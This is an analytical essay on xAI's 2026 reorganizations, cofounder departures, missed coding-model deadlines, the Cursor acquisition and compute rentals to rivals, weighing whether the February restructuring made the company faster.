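Musk had said at the all-hands that Macrohard would probably become the company's most important project. A month later, xAI had reportedly paused it. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes the pause to the loss of staff, including Pohlen, who had run the project for only a few weeks.

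These exits are hard to explain with Musk's argument that some people suit a company's early stages better than its later ones. He had just chosen Kroiss, Zhang and Pohlen to lead xAI into its later stage, so he presumably thought they suited it. Either he misjudged all three, or something other than the company's stage determined who stayed.

Musk could reply that none of the founders turned out to suit a large company. This has some support, since several of the managers who came in afterwards were from SpaceX, a much bigger organization. But if the argument covers even people he had promoted a month earlier, it can explain any departure, so it does little to explain Wu's or Ba's.

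Zhang's case also casts doubt on how well the new structure worked while it lasted. Musk blamed him for problems with the coding product, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters summarized on 13 March. Officially, Zhang ran Imagine and Kroiss ran coding. The blame may have been fair, since Zhang had told the all-hands that he was working with Kroiss on coding. But the main advantage of organizing by product is that one person answers for each product, and xAI didn't have that for coding, the product Musk cared about most.

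### "Not built right first time around"

On 12 March, the day Zhang announced he was leaving, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". He compared the rebuilding to an earlier one at Tesla. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports that Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang, also left.

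In February, Musk compared xAI to a growing organism. The comparison implied that xAI was changing as a normal part of growth, as an embryo does when it loses its tail, and not because it had been badly built. By March, he was describing its foundations as faulty.

Musk may have believed both explanations. He could have introduced a structure meant for a larger company in February, then found deeper faults when he looked more closely at the work. Or he may have already known about the faults and chosen a kinder explanation while the people responsible were still there. Either way, the March post makes it less likely that growth was his main reason for the February changes.

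The post also suggests that the reorganization hadn't made xAI faster, since a manager who has just sped up his company doesn't usually announce four weeks later that he is rebuilding it from the bottom. The cofounders had built much of what Musk was calling badly built, so his words fit the view that he was right to replace them at least as well as they fit The Next Web's view that his admission "appeared to validate the co-founders' decision to leave".

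### Reviewers from SpaceX and Tesla

The Financial Times reported that "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla audited xAI, which led to several dismissals. The report shows Musk removing people to improve the company's performance, which makes it more believable that he had done the same a month earlier, as he wrote in February. It gives less support to his explanation that some people no longer fit the company as it grew, because the reviewers judged people on the quality of their work, and an engineer can do poor work in a company of any size. The audit also came after the reorganization that was supposed to have dealt with the people who did not fit.

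According to the same report, staff complained that the upheaval was hurting morale and keeping xAI from reaching its potential. Researchers were still leaving of their own accord, some because of burnout under Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands and some for better offers elsewhere. To replace them, recruiters were going back to candidates xAI had once rejected, often offering more money.

None of this proves that the dismissals slowed xAI down. Staff who have just watched colleagues lose their jobs are likely to think the cuts were a mistake, and a few weak engineers can take up more of a small team's time than they save. But every replacement needs weeks or months to learn the company's code.

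### A second reorganization in April

In early April Michael Nicolls, who ran Starlink at SpaceX and had become xAI's president, announced another reorganization in a memo to staff. He wrote that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors, according to *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*.

Nicolls largely undid Musk's February structure, which had divided the engineers by product, and organized them mostly by stage of work instead. Devendra Chaplot, a recent hire who had worked at Facebook and Thinking Machines, took charge of pre-training, and Aditya Gupta took charge of post-training. Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who had come from the coding company Cursor in March, took charge of a single product team covering the main Grok model, voice and Imagine.

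Coding kept its own post-training lead, Beibin Li, and image and video training also had separate leads. But someone who wanted to fix a weakness in Grok's coding might now have to wait on Chaplot for the underlying model, Li for the fine-tuning and Madaan for the tools, and product groups were meant to remove that kind of waiting.

The reversal has at least two possible explanations. Nicolls may have concluded that product groups did not make xAI faster. Or he may have thought they were a good idea but needed strong leaders, three of whom had left. The second explanation is more favorable to the February plan, but a structure that depended on particular people was still a poor choice for xAI because it was losing them.

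Nicolls also called the training performance of xAI's computers "embarrassingly low" and promised a large improvement within two months. He was probably referring to utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful training. The time a training run takes is roughly

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

so a laboratory that raises utilization from 20% to 40% finishes the same run in half the time without buying a single chip.

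Utilization is hard to raise on a large cluster. An engineer at the all-hands explained that 100,000 chips have to work in lockstep, completing a training step about every five seconds, while switches fail and chips burn out. If each chip failed only once in five years, a cluster of that size would lose one about every 26 minutes. The engineer said that when xAI was preparing to train Grok 3, its software stopped working properly at 30,000 chips, and the team had to rewrite almost half of it.

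Solving a problem like this depends much more on a few engineers who know the training software very well than on who reports to whom. In February Musk had made Kroiss responsible for that software in addition to coding, but Kroiss had left by the time Nicolls wrote his memo.

The February plan should also have let product heads decide more without waiting for Musk, but he seems to have become more involved. Briefly's *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup* excerpts an account, based partly on current and former employees, of six months in which Musk ran a huge group chat at all hours, directed product changes and reassigned engineers. Leadership roles narrowed, and one employee described a constant "fire drill". Decisions can be very quick when the chief executive makes them himself in a chat, but teams lose some of the time saved whenever he changes his mind about what they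 should build.

### Two missed dates for coding

Musk's forecasts for coding are the best test of the reorganization, because he set them himself and coding was the priority. At the all-hands on 10 February, he predicted that Grok's coding model would be "state-of-the-art" in two to three months, or between 10 April and 10 May. (Babu and Hu of Reuters reported the same forecast.) By March he was giving a later date. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* reports that he conceded at a conference that Grok trailed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and that xAI aimed to close the gap by mid-2026.

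The first forecast was extremely ambitious. If Grok was six months behind the best coding models in February, catching up in three months meant improving three times as fast as its rivals, because it had to close the six-month gap and match the three months of progress they would make in the meantime. The six months is a guess, but closing any substantial gap in that time would have required Grok to improve much faster than its rivals.

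On 22 April, inside the two-to-three-month window, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some xAI staff were coding with rival tools such as Anthropic's Claude instead of Grok. Some SpaceX engineers had also been slow to adopt Grok because it was less effective. In February, Kroiss had told the all-hands that his team ran Grok's coding model for hours at a time to debug the training system, and that the current model was helping to train the next one. That may have been true of his team, but engineers who can freely use their employer's coding model and still choose a competitor's are unlikely to think their employer's is the best in the world.

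By the end of May, Musk had stopped giving dates, at least in public. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026), he wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether his AI effort will be the best, but that he would never give up. Grok was still in its fourth generation, as it had been at the all-hands, but companies choose their own version numbers, so this may not reflect how fast xAI was working.

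The second date passed as well. At a meeting around 15 August, Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their fields while xAI had "fallen behind", and that he wasn't used to losing. This account comes from a report in The Information, based on five unnamed insiders, which Pearl (2026) summarizes in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*. In November the New York Times reported that he had told employees much the same and had shown hundreds of engineers data on how far they trailed.

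What Musk told his staff about the gap is weaker evidence than an independent benchmark, and he had a reason to exaggerate it if he wanted them to work harder. But he had a stronger reason to play it down, because SpaceX went public in June and its share price depended partly on confidence in its AI. His spending also suggests that he believed what he told them.

### The $60 billion purchase of Cursor

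SpaceX announced a partnership with Cursor in April that included an option to buy the company. It said in June that it would go ahead, and it completed the purchase in August for $60 billion. That was about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor the previous November, and close to a quarter of the $250 billion SpaceX had paid for all of xAI, including X.

Musk told Cursor's staff that he had bought the company to catch up. He would have had much less need to catch up if the coding group he created in February had met its target. SpaceX might still have wanted Cursor even if Grok had been the best coding model available, because Cursor came with customers and a product that programmers already used.

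The purchase is also hard to reconcile with another of Musk's February predictions. He told the all-hands that by the end of 2026 people might not bother writing code, because AI would directly produce the binary, the instructions a processor executes. That deadline is a few weeks away. If Musk had been confident in the prediction, he would probably not have spent $60 billion in August on a company whose main business was helping people write code.

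Pearl reports that 45 employees had also left Cursor since April, though the company was hiring quickly and its total headcount had grown.

### Staff losses after the cofounders

The Information had counted more than 50 exits by May, not including the cofounders. Anthony Armstrong, the chief financial officer, left in April, according to the same outlet's organization chart. He was the second person to leave that post in little more than a year. xAI also cut several of its own recruiters that spring, even though it had been "hiring aggressively" in February.

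Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that in June Jack Garabedian, an engineer from Starlink, replaced Diego Pasini as head of the team whose hundreds of experts help train Grok. By then SpaceX people also ran xAI itself, its computing infrastructure and its data. Musk used them mainly for management and infrastructure and hired outsiders to train the models. That was a sensible division, but it left many of the people in charge new to the company, the field or both.

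In the filings for its public offering, SpaceX described all this in very general terms, warning investors that it was continuing to make "changes in personnel" and "organizational restructurings" as it absorbed the businesses it had bought. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reported that an investor group had objected in a letter. The group argued that the departures and Musk's remark about rebuilding might call for an impairment test, and complained that SpaceX had not discussed one.

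A company carries out an impairment test when it suspects that an asset is worth less than its accounts show. If SpaceX's books valued a business at $10 billion, for example, and SpaceX could now recover only $7 billion from it, SpaceX would have to report a $3 billion loss. The letter doesn't show that xAI had lost value, but it does show that some investors took Musk's March post as bad news about the company and did not see the departures as a routine step toward making it faster.

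### The November cuts to Imagine

At the all-hands, Musk had held up Imagine as the example for coding and Macrohard to follow. A member of the Imagine team said its models would probably make videos of 10 or 20 minutes in one go by the end of the year. Musk predicted that most AI computing would eventually go into real-time video, with xAI in the lead.

In early November SpaceX laid off most of the Imagine team, around 60 people, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. A short item on the Chinese business news site 钛媒体, *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, adds that a few people stayed to keep the product running while the company moved resources to coding tools and an agent called Grok Bot. xAI had also cut parts of the Imagine and Macrohard teams earlier in the year.

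The business case for the cuts is decent. Companies pay a lot for coding tools, while people make videos largely for fun, and a laboratory that is behind in every field may do better to catch up in one. Concentrating on coding could well make xAI faster at it. Judged against the February plan, though, the result is poor. Nine months after the all-hands, Musk had cut Imagine to a very small staff, coding depended on a company he had bought, and Macrohard had gone through a pause and layoffs.

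### Renting computers to competitors

At the all-hands, a speaker for the coding group offered recruits access to computing power equal to a million Nvidia H100 chips. From May, SpaceX was renting computing capacity to Anthropic, one of the rivals the coding group was supposed to beat. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month. Musk called the deal short-term and wrote, "We might need it back at some point."

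SpaceX has since rented out more computing capacity. IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report, gives the terms from Anthropic's prospectus. The agreements run to 2029, are worth up to $120.5 billion, and will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expected to do in December. Google pays another $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips. Musk was right that he can get Anthropic's share back fairly soon, because either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice after early 2027, but he has shown little sign of wanting it back.

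Musk told employees that renting out data centers paid better than keeping them entirely for the company's own AI. In August he briefly renamed the engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". The name may have been partly a joke or a goad, but he also warned that he might fire anyone who wasted chips while the company was losing. He had some engineers justify their chip use in the chat every week. In February the speaker for the Grok group had promised recruits that they could just do things, without writing documents first.

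The rentals also make the reorganization harder to judge. A laboratory with fewer chips trains fewer models and tries fewer ideas, so some of xAI's slowness later in the year may come from Musk's decision to rent out capacity. But he started renting it out when the first coding deadline had passed or was about to, and he said he did so because xAI was already behind.

### How long a rebuild takes

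Musk's best defense is that it is too early to judge. Preparing the data for a large model takes months, as does training it. The people he hired in March could hardly have shaped a major model before the summer, and Cursor's staff only moved onto SpaceXAI's messaging system in mid-August. The combined team's work may not be visible until 2027.

The Starlink precedent helps Musk because SpaceX launched its first production satellites 11 months after he fired the managers. Eleven months from the all-hands would be January 2027. Someone judging the Starlink firings after ten months would have seen many managers gone and no production satellites in orbit.

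Unlike with Starlink, where he met the date he set, Musk missed both of the dates he set at xAI. The defense also fits the March rebuild much better than the February reorganization. In February, Musk told his staff that xAI was already faster than anyone else and would have a leading coding model by the spring. He did not ask them to be patient for a year. If the company needed new foundations, dividing it into four groups would not have been enough.

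Even a successful model in 2027 would be weak evidence that the February plan worked, because so little of the plan is left. The success would more plausibly be due to the people who arrived later, Cursor, or the money from renting out chips.

### No second xAI to compare with

xAI could have sped up after the reorganization and still fallen further behind the leaders, if they sped up more. Suppose that it was four months behind them in February and six months behind in November. Over those nine months it would have made seven months' worth of the leaders' progress, moving at about 78% of their pace, which could still be faster than its own pace in 2025.

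These numbers are invented, but real ones wouldn't show what the reorganization did either, because we don't know how xAI would have fared without it. Musk changed all the product groups at once, so none of them kept the old structure for comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic are poor comparisons too, because they had different staff, more customers and no merger with a rocket company. The reorganization's effects are also hard to separate from those of the merger eight days earlier, the ongoing scandal over Grok's images, and the departure of most of the remaining founders soon after.

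xAI went from four months behind to six, but the reorganization still helped if xAI would have fallen eight months behind under the old structure. If it would have stayed four months behind with Wu still running the reasoning team and Ba still in charge of research, the reorganization set it back two months.
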